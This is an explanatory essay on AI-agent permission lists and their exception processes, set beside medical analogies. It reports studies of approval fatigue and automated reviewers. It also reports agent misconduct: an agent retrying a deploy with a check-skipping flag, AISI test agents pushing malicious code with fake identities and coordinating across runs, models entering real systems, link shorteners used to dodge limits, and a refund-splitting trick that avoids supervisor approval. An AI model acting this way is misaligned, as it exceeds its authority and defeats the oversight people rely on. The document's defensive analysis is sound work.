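The number of alerts makes careful review difficult. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients in two other Saudi hospitals. Doctors overrode 95% of the alerts and gave no reason for 37.7%. Reviewers examined a sample of 307 alerts and found that doctors were most often wrong to override those about drug allergies, which can kill. A doctor who has dismissed dozens of duplicate-drug warnings that day can easily dismiss an allergy warning too.

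Recorded override rates may also miss some overrides. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* found that many doctors who cancelled an order after an alert later entered it again, so it counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override. Agents sometimes do something similar. In one incident at Anthropic, a command to deploy software failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check.

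### Emergency access to patient records

Hospitals limit which records each staff member can open, but a patient may arrive unconscious on a ward where nobody has permission to see their history. Many record systems therefore have an emergency override, known as "breaking the glass", which lets staff give themselves access. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a doctoral thesis by Lillian Røstad, explains that care is too unpredictable for strict rules, and that getting the information matters more than privacy in a crisis.

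*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined one hospital system's access logs and concluded that staff used this override too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites figures from Norway, according to which staff had used self-authorisation to open roughly half of 100,000 patients' records, and about 45% of the system's users had done so. These figures are second-hand and approximate.

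Most of these staff were probably just doing their jobs. The normal permissions fitted the work badly, so people used the emergency route every day, which ruined it as a safeguard. An auditor can check every case if staff break the glass ten times a day, but nobody can find one nosy employee among tens of thousands of ordinary uses.

### Approval prompts

For coding agents, the exception process is usually a prompt that asks the user to approve an action. The 93% approval rate for Claude Code mentioned earlier has since risen to 97%, according to figures Anthropic reported in August 2026. Users rejected far more of the agent's plans, 39% of them. A plan is easier to judge than a shell command and gives the user more to disagree with.

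Anthropic tested how well people review these prompts by hiring 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer, and Anthropic published the result while promoting an automated replacement for prompts. Still, real developers would have to be several times more careful than the testers for prompts to be a good safeguard.

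Developers' accounts also suggest that many approve actions without much scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents about seven kinds of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. Of the respondents, 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the share was 61%. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for this, because a command can delete data or leak a password without leaving any trace in the code.

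Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more of these approvals for six of the seven kinds of action.

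The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. Some quick approvals are also sensible, for instance when a sandbox would contain any damage. It is more worrying that only 20% of respondents said they logged or audited their agents' actions, because without a log nobody can find the bad approvals later.

### A game about approving commands

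People do better when they are looking for threats. Alex Wauters built a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays and found that the average player missed about one threat in three.

Players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, but 35.0% of those that went beyond the task, for example by opening a file of stored passwords. The command they missed most often, which 64.7% approved, ran a script named "analyze". The name sounds harmless, but the script sent data to an outside server, and the game displayed the script's contents just above the prompt. Players also blocked many safe commands. For example, 45% refused to let the agent delete old build files, a routine task for developers.

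About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and the players knew it was a test. Real threats are much rarer, so developers at work are probably less alert, though they usually aren't timed. Anthropic's experiment suggests that the lower alertness matters more than the lack of time pressure.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests for actions outside its list, and 10 of them are harmful. A reviewer who misses a third of the harmful requests would approve about three of them, and one who does no better than Anthropic's testers would approve about nine. Their overall approval rates would still be almost the same. If both approve all 990 harmless requests, the first approves 99.3% of the total and the second 99.9%, compared with 99.0% for a perfect reviewer.

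Harmless requests also outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1 in this example. If the first reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of the harmless ones, it makes about 50 needless refusals for every seven useful ones. A reviewer in that position will be tempted to relax, as doctors do with alerts.

Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That click adds the command to the list. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off, and in those sessions E contains nearly everything the user's account can do.

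### Models that approve on a person's behalf

Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer a second model that decides in the user's place. In OpenAI's version, the agent works inside a sandbox and asks for approval to do anything outside it. A separate reviewer agent considers the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. If the reviewer refuses, it gives a reason, and the agent must find a safer way or ask the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as a change of reviewer that grants no new permissions.

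*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran in the sandbox without needing approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four refusals the agent found a safer alternative, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user, so a person had to make three decisions instead of 720.

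An approval rate of 99% doesn't show whether the reviewer is any good, so OpenAI also tested it on invented dangerous cases. The reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent went too far. Across three kinds of action prompted by injected text, it refused 99.3%. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer isn't a security guarantee and that testers have misled it into approving commands.

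Anthropic's reviewer refused 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to its paid testers. In an earlier test, on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, it missed 17%. In those misses, it usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, if a user said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), the reviewer might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic hasn't found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

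An outside test found much worse results, with Anthropic's system missing 81% of the risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* One reason is that many of the risky changes were edits to files inside the agent's project. The system allows these edits without consulting the reviewer, so the exception process could not stop them.

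The table applies these miss rates to the 10 harmful requests in the example.

| Approver | Test | Harmful requests missed | Passed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game players | Timed game, one command in three a threat | About 34% | About 3 |
| Paid testers | One dangerous command in a coding session | 86% | About 9 |
| Anthropic's reviewer | The same dangerous commands | 11% | About 1 |
| Anthropic's reviewer, earlier test | 52 real cases of overstepping | 17% | About 2 |
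| Anthropic's reviewer, outside test | Deliberately ambiguous requests | 81% | About 8 |
| OpenAI's reviewer | Invented cases of overstepping | 10% | About 1 |

Only the second and third rows use the same commands, so the others aren't directly comparable. They are good evidence that a model is better than an inattentive person at spotting clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic concedes in its earlier article that the model may be worse than someone who reviews every action carefully, and the company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

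Miss rates also matter more if the agent can keep trying. If each attempt has an 11% chance of approval and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten is approved is 69%. Anthropic's system goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row, which lowers the chance to about 30%, but the user will probably approve the next request.

### Seeing what a command does

Some of these mistakes happen because the approver sees only the text of a command, which may not show what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project. In one project it removes only the build folder, but in another it also removes the source code and its entire history.

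Like Tether, the monitor described earlier, Caper runs a command before deciding whether to allow it. It saves a copy of the agent's isolated workspace, then runs the command in the workspace and records which files it changed, which secrets it read and which connections it tried to make. A model compares a short report of these effects with the user's task. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

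In tests on 682 tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 14.8% for each of six existing systems. When the harm was hidden inside a tool that the command ran, the rate was 7.8% with Caper and at least 35.3% with the others. Caper wrongly blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

This works only for actions that the system can undo. Caper can't retrieve data that has left the workspace, so it blocks outgoing connections during the trial run. The shop couldn't try out an $80 refund this way, because the money would already have gone to the customer.

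### Keeping the agent away from its approver

Jungco (2026) reports in *AI Agents Bypassed Spending Limits* that AI agents have been able to reach the channel that approved their own limits. An agent must not be able to read, write or imitate anything that counts as approval. The support agent reads tickets and sends emails, so the supervisor shouldn't approve refunds by email or with a note on the ticket. The supervisor should instead log in to a separate system that the agent can't reach and that shows the shop's own record of the order.

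An approval should also cover no more than the case requires. The supervisor should approve one refund of $80 on one order, just as Alice should approve the exact text of her email. Proposals for emergency access follow the same principle. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes releasing only the patient records relevant to the emergency and making every override auditable. For company systems, *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) recommends emergency accounts that have no permissions until several people approve a temporary grant, and an immediate alert to the security team. That would be excessive for controlling a lamp, but it seems reasonable before an agent changes a production database.

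Even a well-designed escalation process needs a manageable number of cases. Utah's prescription agent escalated 28% of its early requests. If the support agent did the same with 1,000 tickets a day, one supervisor would get 280 cases, or one every 1.7 minutes of an eight-hour shift. The supervisor would soon be approving cases as quickly as Claude Code's users approve requests. The shop would do better to find out why so many cases fall outside the list.

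### The cost of refusing

An operator could avoid all these problems by refusing every exception, so that E is empty and the guarantee holds in full, but people then find ways around the list. Trębacz and colleagues report that users frustrated by Codex's restrictions switch to a mode with no sandbox or write very broad rules. One settings file they found always allowed the agent to start a second copy of Codex with its protections off. In discussing its code-reviewing agent, OpenAI also argues that people will bypass any defence that is slow, noisy or cumbersome.

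Refusing all exceptions can let through more harmful requests than reviewing them, if it leads users to switch the list off. Suppose there are 10 harmful requests, spread evenly among users, and a quarter of users switch the list off because the operator refuses all exceptions. On average, 2.5 of the 10 get through. An approver who misses 11% would let through only 1.1, provided that nobody switched the list off. Under these assumptions, refusing everything is safer only if the share of users who switch the list off is smaller than the share of harmful requests the approver would miss. Real users may switch it off mainly for safe tasks, which would favour refusing everything, or mainly for difficult ones, which would favour using an approver.

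Organisations feel this pressure too. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 70% said they let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that nobody wants to disrupt a useful agent, so organisations put off restricting it until they understand it better, which he said rarely happens.

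A reasonable compromise is to refuse a few kinds of exception outright and review the rest. For example, Anthropic's reviewer is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave the automated mode or run the command personally. Alabama similarly bans controlled substances in pharmacists' agreements.

The shop can be stricter than a software company because its customers can't switch off the agent's list. But the shop's manager can change the list, and may decide after enough refund requests for broken lamps that raising the refund limit is easier than approving each refund.

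## Why do permission lists grow, and what keeps them in check?

A permission list can grow in four ways. The shop might add an entry, such as one for changing delivery addresses. It might loosen a limit, such as raising the refund cap from $50 to $100. It might turn an exception into a rule, so that cases involving broken lamps no longer need a supervisor. Or a programmer might update the function behind an entry so that it allows more, even though the entry's text stays the same.

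What a list permits can change even when its text doesn't, and these changes are the easiest to miss. Suppose the support agent may fetch delivery updates from a courier's website. If the courier goes out of business and someone else buys the web address, the new owner decides what the agent reads there. The problem is worse for coding agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a user who approves the command `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever code that script contains. If the agent can also edit the script, it can widen its own permissions without anyone editing the list.

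### Why unused entries stay

People complain when the list lacks an entry they need, but nobody notices an entry the agent never uses. Parkinson and colleagues likewise argue that excess permissions persist because their holders mostly never use them. Many lists also start out too broad. Surapani and colleagues note that agents are valuable because they are flexible, which tempts developers to give them a wide range of tools and credentials from the start.

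Ordinary computing systems grant far more permissions than needed. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2023 Microsoft report on cloud services, in which people and programs used only 1% of the permissions they held. They also cite a 2022 study of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are automated routines for jobs such as testing code, that found 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. These figures measure the excess but don't show whether permissions were too broad from the start or grew over time. Microsoft also sells security products for managing access, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

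### From approvals to standing permissions

Users of coding agents often widen their permission lists one prompt at a time. In OpenCode, a coding agent, answering "always allow" saves a rule broader than the command on the screen. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), OpenCode uses a table of about 130 commands, generated by a language model, to set how many words of the command the rule keeps. For git, it keeps two, so approving one ordinary commit, which saves a set of changes, creates the rule `git commit *`. That rule also covers a commit that replaces the previous one or skips the project's automatic checks, though it is still much narrower than a rule for all of git.

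Many users eventually stop reviewing actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in over 40%. Some of the increase may come from users changing a default they never liked, and users who stay for hundreds of sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that they have switched from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. That seems plausible, and this kind of oversight works well for code that someone can restore, but interrupting an agent can't undo an email it has already sent.

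It is harder to say how much harm this does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of trouble and found that 80 (28%) involved users who had turned on automatic approval. That percentage may be no higher than the share of sessions that run with automatic approval.

People who keep reviewing also change their habits. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents. On average, reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Yu and colleagues think the reviewers mostly grew used to approving, because those whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments.

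Better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments, though, and Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality directly. They did find that approval tracked a reviewer's experience more closely than calendar time, which suggests that steady improvement in the agents isn't the whole explanation. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and becoming less careful over time. A hundred staff approvals of an action are therefore not, on their own, a good reason for a manager to add it to the list.

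### What one more entry adds

Adding one drug to a list of 192 creates 192 new pairs, one with each existing drug, and 18,336 new triples, one with each existing pair. A committee usually judges the new drug alone or against the drugs it might replace, so it may never consider most of these combinations.

Adding an entry to a list of n creates n new pairs and n(n − 1)/2 new triples, so combinations grow much faster than the list. Suppose the shop adds one entry a month to its original four and never removes any. After two years it has 28 entries, seven times as many. Pairs have increased from 6 to 378, and triples from 4 to 3,276, which is 819 times as many.

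Looser limits and updated tools make old reviews out of date, even though they don't change these counts. If the email function gains attachments, someone needs to reconsider every combination that includes email. If the refund cap rises from $50 to $100, losing more than $1,000 takes 11 refunds instead of 21.

### The British nurses' list

A permission list can also grow for good reason, because it was too short. The history of nurse prescribing in Britain is a good example.

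In the 1980s, only doctors and dentists could prescribe in the United Kingdom. Nurses who treated wounds or incontinence often decided what a patient needed and then asked a doctor to sign for it. *Nonmedical Prescribing in the United Kingdom* (Cooper, Guillaume and colleagues, 2008) quotes a 1989 government report on this practice: "a doctor often rubber-stamps a prescribing decision taken by a nurse". The report called for whoever made the decision to have both the power to prescribe and the responsibility that came with it. The government then created a list of what nurses could prescribe themselves, much as an agent's whitelist might grow to include an action that people routinely approve.

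| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Parliament lets district nurses and health visitors prescribe |
| 1994 | Pilots begin with a list of dressings, catheters, stoma products and some medicines |
| 1998 | All suitably trained district nurses and health visitors can use the list |
| 2001 | Any nurse with the right qualification can use it |
| 2002 | Nurses with further training get an extended list with more prescription-only drugs |
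| 2003 | Trained nurses and pharmacists can prescribe most drugs under a plan agreed with a doctor and the patient |
| 2005 | These plans can include nearly all controlled drugs |
| 2006 | Trained nurses can prescribe almost any licensed drug within their competence, without a plan, and the extended list ends |

The extended list grew quickly. *A comparison of the clinical effectiveness and costs of mental health nurse supplementary prescribing* reports that it began with 120 medicines for minor injuries and illnesses, palliative care and health promotion. By 2005, it had about 240 medicines for 110 conditions, and 6,100 nurses had qualified to use it, according to Pharmafile's *Complete prescribing power proposed for nurses and pharmacists*.

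Each entry was narrow because official guidance, reproduced in *Extending independent nurse prescribing*, tied every drug to specified conditions. This is much like fixing the recipient and template of an agent's emails, and it had similar drawbacks. In *The future of non-medical prescribing is here and now*, James gives the example of aspirin, which nurses could prescribe at 300 mg for a headache but not at 75 mg to protect the heart.

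Latter, Maben and colleagues (2005), in *An Evaluation of Extended Formulary Independent Nurse Prescribing*, surveyed 246 nurses who used the list. The vast majority found it unhelpfully restrictive. About a fifth prescribed fewer than five items a week, and the reason they gave most often was the list. Some nurses still asked doctors to sign prescriptions for them, so the list hadn't fully solved the problem it was created for.

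The nurses' most common request was for more antibiotics, but 18% of them disagreed that they were aware of the issues around antibiotic resistance. Demand for an entry shows that it would be useful, but not that the people who want it have considered its risks.

By then the government had concluded that adding drugs piecemeal took too much time and labour. Its 2005 consultation offered several alternatives. *Nurse prescribing* (James, 2005) describes one that would have dropped the list of conditions and kept a limited list of drugs, and another that would have done the reverse. The government dropped both lists. The British Medical Association was dismayed, and one medical critic had already called nurse prescribing a "dangerous and uncontrolled experiment".

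### Was the growth safe?

The evaluations mostly support the government. In 2005, under the extended list, medical experts judged that nurses generally prescribed appropriately. After the list had ended, *Evaluation of nurse and pharmacist independent prescribing* (Latter, Blenkinsopp and colleagues, 2010) again found prescribing safe and clinically appropriate overall.

For the second evaluation, experts rated recordings of 100 consultations with nurses and pharmacists on ten questions, such as whether the patient needed the drug. *Implementation of independent nurse prescribing in UK mental health settings* reports that between 79% and 93.5% of the ratings were "appropriate" on nine of the questions. On the tenth, whether the prescriber chose the cheapest of equally useful drugs, the figure was 69.5%. In another review, of nurses' case notes in emergency and sexual health care, 99.4% of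 cases were judged safe.

Like the studies of pharmacists, these evaluations can't rule out rare harms or isolate the effect of the list.

The studies do point to a weakness in how nurses check for drug combinations. In 2005, nurses asked about current prescriptions in only about three quarters of observed consultations, and they asked less often about allergies and over-the-counter drugs. The 2010 evaluation called for more preparation for treating patients with several conditions, who are also likely to take several drugs. A longer list makes these omissions more dangerous because nurses can prescribe more drugs that might interact with what the patient already takes.

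On balance the growth was probably right, but it came with conditions that an agent's list often lacks. Nurses had to complete extra training, part of it under a doctor's supervision, and stay within their own competence, whereas an agent's operator can raise a limit in a minute without changing anything about the agent. James expected diabetes nurses to keep to a small range of drugs they knew well, which would give each nurse a short, unwritten list. The expansion also left out many nurses. In 2007, fewer than 13,000 of the almost 42,000 British nurses with a prescribing qualification could use the full formulary.

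### Idaho's general criteria

In the US state of Idaho, general criteria replaced part of the list of what pharmacists can prescribe without a doctor. Pharmacists there could already prescribe fluoride supplements, vaccines, adrenaline injectors, drugs that reverse opioid overdoses, treatments for quitting smoking and skin tests for tuberculosis, according to Idaho State University's training slides. In July 2018, the state added drugs for several common conditions, including flu, strep throat and urinary infections, as well as statins for people with diabetes, according to NACDS (2018), a trade association for pharmacy chains.

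Each change needed new rules or a new law. The section of the Idaho Code (2019) on pharmacists' powers records 13 amendments since 1979, eight of them between 2015 and 2019, though some may not have widened those powers. The 2019 amendment let pharmacists prescribe any drug that fits certain broad categories, instead of adding responsibilities one at a time, as the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, explains. For example, a pharmacist may prescribe a drug for its approved use if the patient doesn't need a new diagnosis, or if the condition is minor and usually clears up on its own (summarised in Birth Control Pharmacist's *Idaho*). Controlled drugs, compounded drugs and biological products remain off limits.

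The California State Board of Pharmacy also adopted a broader rule for pharmacists' work. Its *Standard of Care Committee Report* (2022) describes the rule as allowing any act that the law doesn't expressly prohibit, as long as the act meets two criteria, one of which is that it fits the pharmacist's education, training or experience. This is essentially a deny list with conditions, the design that Saltzer and Schroeder argued against. It may suit pharmacists because they can recognise a bad idea that no law mentions and can lose their licences for acting on it.

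For an agent, the same approach would lose most of the guarantee. An enforcement point can't assess whether an illness is minor or a customer's complaint is reasonable, so a model would have to decide, and an attacker may be able to influence it. Criteria would be more useful for deciding what goes on the list. The shop could agree to add an action quickly if staff can reverse it and it affects only the customer on the ticket. The enforcement point would still check requests against a fixed list, but staff wouldn't have to debate every addition from scratch.

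### Expiry dates

Expiry dates counter the usual incentive to leave entries on a permission list. An entry nobody needs disappears unless someone asks to keep it, and people soon notice if a useful one lapses. Alabama's two-year renewal for pharmacists' agreements works this way, as long as people don't renew out of habit.

An agent's permissions can expire within a single task. *CreepScope* measures the effect of this by counting the permissions the agent has but doesn't need at each step, then adding up the counts. The total excess is Σₜ |Aₜ \ Pₜ|, where Aₜ is the set of permissions the agent could use at step t and Pₜ is the set it needs at that step.

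Suppose an agent reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message, and each step needs a different permission. If the agent has all three permissions throughout, it holds two it doesn't need at each step, for a total excess of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If it gains each permission when first needed and then keeps it, the excess is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission also expires after its step, the excess is zero.

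In a small test, an agent using a fairly weak model, Qwen2 7B, had to read, draft, send and archive a message in a simulated mailbox. After sending the message, it received a fake delivery receipt containing instructions to send another to an outsider. The agent sent the second message in all nine runs where it still had permission to send, and in none of the three where that permission had expired. It completed the required steps in every run.

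The researchers tested only one workflow and told the software in advance what each step needed. A real system would have to work that out. An injection that arrived just before the approved message could also have used the permission while it was still valid.

Parkinson and colleagues propose charging agents for temporary permissions. An agent would start with a small set of permissions and draw on a limited budget for more, within bounds set by its owner. More powerful permissions and repeated requests would cost more. The price would also rise as the permissions the agent had held in that session came closer to a forbidden combination. If φ is the share of that combination the agent has reached, the system would multiply the price by 1/(1 − φ). For the Rule of Two's three properties, the multiplier would be 1.5 with one property and 3 with two, and the system would refuse the third.

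If the agent kept needing the same extra permission, the owner would get a request to make it permanent. That would at least make the list's growth deliberate. The idea is untested, and Parkinson and colleagues warn that individually reasonable additions can still add up to too much.

Computing a new list for every task, as Noyan proposes, would also stop permissions from building up between tasks. But the classifier isn't reliable enough yet, and the catalogue it chooses from could still grow.

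### Removing entries and pinning tools

Operators can also remove entries that the agent hasn't used for some time. This requires a log of what the agent uses, which few of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey kept. Some rarely used entries are important, so an owner should be able to mark them as worth keeping. A pharmacist, for example, might go a year without prescribing an adrenaline injector or a drug that reverses an opioid overdose, but either one can save a life. Removing unused entries also doesn't lower a generous refund limit that the agent uses every day.

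Pinning helps when a tool changes but its list entry doesn't. The enforcement point stores a cryptographic hash of the approved version, as application allowlists do, and refuses any other version until someone reviews it, but this also delays security fixes. Pinning can't do much about a service on someone else's computer, because its owner can change what it does without changing anything the shop can check. For the courier's website, an entry that expires with the shop's contract would be better.

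### Reviewing additions against the whole list

None of these measures shows whether a new entry is dangerous in combination with the old ones, which is Parisel's objection to reviewing permissions one at a time. Hospitals partly address this with scheduled reviews of whole drug classes. The shop could group its entries by what they do, reviewing those that move money one month and those that send data outside another month. This would help reviewers find duplicates and inconsistent limits, but they would also have to look across groups to catch leaks.

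The best time to check combinations is when someone proposes an addition. At one minute per pair, checking a new drug against 192 others takes 3.2 hours, which seems reasonable for an entry that may stay for years. A committee that does this for every drug from the start eventually covers all 18,336 pairs without having to check them all at once. Checking every triple that includes the new drug would take more than seven working weeks, so the committee would have to rely on rules about groups of drugs, such as the one for the kidney trio.

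Software can rerun a path analysis after every change to an agent's permission list or to a tool, and a check like Progent's can flag any edit that widens what the list allows. Someone still has to decide whether the wider list is acceptable, and may get used to saying yes. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating the people who review agents' code and rechecking long runs of approvals. The shop could do the same with requests to widen the list, and it shouldn't let anyone approve their own request.

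## Does the same list contain a more capable agent?

Even if the shop freezes its list and pins every tool, the agent can still change. AI companies keep releasing stronger models, and the shop will probably switch to one. The new model can take the same actions as the old one, but it may be able to do more with them.

The argument for worrying about this has four steps:

1. A permission list fixes which actions an agent can take.
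2. What an agent can bring about with those actions depends on how well it chooses and orders them.
3. Newer models choose and order actions better than older ones.
4. So a list that nobody has changed may allow more harm with a newer model.

The second step is the most interesting, because the first is just the guarantee that every permission list provides and few people would dispute the third.

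### Two agents with the same three actions

A simpler support agent might have three permitted actions. It can refund each order once, up to $50. It can split an order in two so that the items can ship separately, but only if the order has had no refund. It can also email the customer. A supervisor is supposed to approve anything over $50.

A customer who ordered two $40 lamps writes that both arrived broken. Two agents use this list, and each tries to get the customer as much of the $80 back as it can. The first looks two steps ahead and considers 3² = 9 plans. The best of them refunds $50. A plan that starts by splitting the order can refund only $40, because it has just one step left. The agent therefore refunds $50 and passes the other $30 to the supervisor.

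The second agent looks three steps ahead and considers 3³ = 27 plans. Only one refunds the full $80, by splitting the order, refunding the first half and then refunding the second. Each action is on the list, and the supervisor never sees the case. If the customer was lying, the shop has lost $80. The same trick works on an order of 20 lamps, and an agent that understands it can find the longer plan without searching through trillions of others.

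S(W) is the set of outcomes that some sequence of permitted actions can reach. Both agents have the same S(W), which includes the unapproved $80 refund, but only the second agent finds a way to reach it. The list therefore limits the possible harm, and that limit stays the same when the model improves, but a more capable agent can get closer to it. If the shop ran the first agent for a year, its logs would contain no unapproved refunds over $50. That would be weak evidence about how a successor would behave, though a manager could easily conclude from it that the list was safe.

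The same list *may* allow a more capable agent to do more harm, but the agent also needs some reason to take the harmful route. Here, eagerness to help the customer is enough. An attacker could supply both a reason and the plan. If a ticket asks the agent to split the order and refund both halves, even a weaker agent doesn't have to work out the plan itself. An operator who has followed David C's advice and assumed that attackers can use the agent's tools directly therefore has less to fear from a more capable model.

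### What a narrow list leaves to skill

The shop can fix this by capping refunds at $50 per customer per day. Splitting the order then gains nothing, so the better planner has no advantage. Similarly, a grandmaster can't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because the game has so few positions that anyone can learn the right reply to each.

This is a good reply to the capability argument where it applies. With fixed templates and a limit of three emails per ticket, even a very capable model has only 8,420 sequences of emails to choose from. A strong model might still leak a birthday through its choice of templates, which a weak one probably couldn't do, but the shop can work out roughly how bad that would be.

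Nobody can check every action allowed by a whitelist entry that permits any Python program, any email or any website. The people who wrote such an entry have seen only the few actions their current agent has tried, so replacing the model is much riskier with these entries than with one that allows refunds up to a fixed amount.

### The AI Security Institute's exercise

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of this kind in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities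 to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

None of these agents broke out of its sandbox. AISI had allowed internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure what the models could do. It had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". This is very close to the capability argument, because the permission stayed the same while the models improved, and the old judgement about its risk went out of date.

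The numbers only partly support the argument. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their combined 44 runs. However, the large gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that skill wasn't the only factor. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, though AISI saw the same behaviour in runs without that fault. AISI can't yet tell to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

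Open internet access also connected runs that were supposed to be separate. Each agent had its own sandbox, but they could all read the same public website. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

AISI is now replacing a broad whitelist entry, internet access, with narrower ones. It is building finer network controls for these tests, and its staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

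### Authority and capability

An agent's authority is what its operator means it to do, and its capability is what its access and skill let it do. In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) uses this difference to distinguish authority failures from containment failures. AISI's was an authority failure, because the agents used access they already had to go far beyond their task. In a containment failure, an agent defeats the controls themselves. Bhushan's example is an incident at OpenAI, where models bypassed isolation controls and got into other organisations' systems.

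Containment failures matter for permission lists because a list's guarantee holds only if the agent cannot tamper with the code that enforces it, and a more capable model is more likely to find a flaw in that code.

Authority failures are harder to notice because every check passes. Bhushan, who designs authorisation systems for companies, wants an agent's permissions to narrow each time it hands work to another agent or tool, and each action to carry proof of whose request it serves. This would help when an agent acts for no one in particular. It wouldn't stop the order-splitting trick, where every step serves a real customer's request and uses a permission the agent was right to have. These remedies limit access, but as an agent becomes more skilled, the gap between what it can do and what it is authorised to do can widen even if its access stays the same.

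Sometimes nobody writes down what an agent is authorised to do. AISI hadn't told its agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. In September, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during security exercises that someone had connected to the internet by mistake. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because it could reach the company's systems. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

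### Do better models show more restraint?

That result supports a second reply to the capability argument. More capable models may also be better at respecting what people want, in which case they would find more of the harmful routes but take fewer of them.

Anthropic simulated the most serious of its four incidents, which involved Mythos 5. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so roughly 30% of the time. Mythos 5.1 is presumably at least as skilled as Mythos 5, so the drop probably reflects more restraint. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real one.

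But restraint hasn't improved steadily. Mythos 5 showed less of it than Opus 4.7, an earlier model. Clearer evidence that the environment was real had little effect on Mythos 5's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, about as capable as Mythos 5, stopped its attack as soon as it realised its target was real, though in most reruns it carried on. Anthropic says its testing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. An operator switching models can't assume the new one will behave better.

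Suppose an old model finds the order-splitting trick in 10% of suitable cases and uses it in half of those, so it splits orders in 5% of suitable cases. If a new model finds the trick in 90% of suitable cases, it has to avoid using it in more than 94% of those cases to do less harm than the old one.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published in October, covers milder cases, most of them outside security exercises. It describes four kinds of behaviour, including using link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages. In another case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), a model working on a statistics project found a token in a state agency's public dashboard that let it search data the agency normally charges for.

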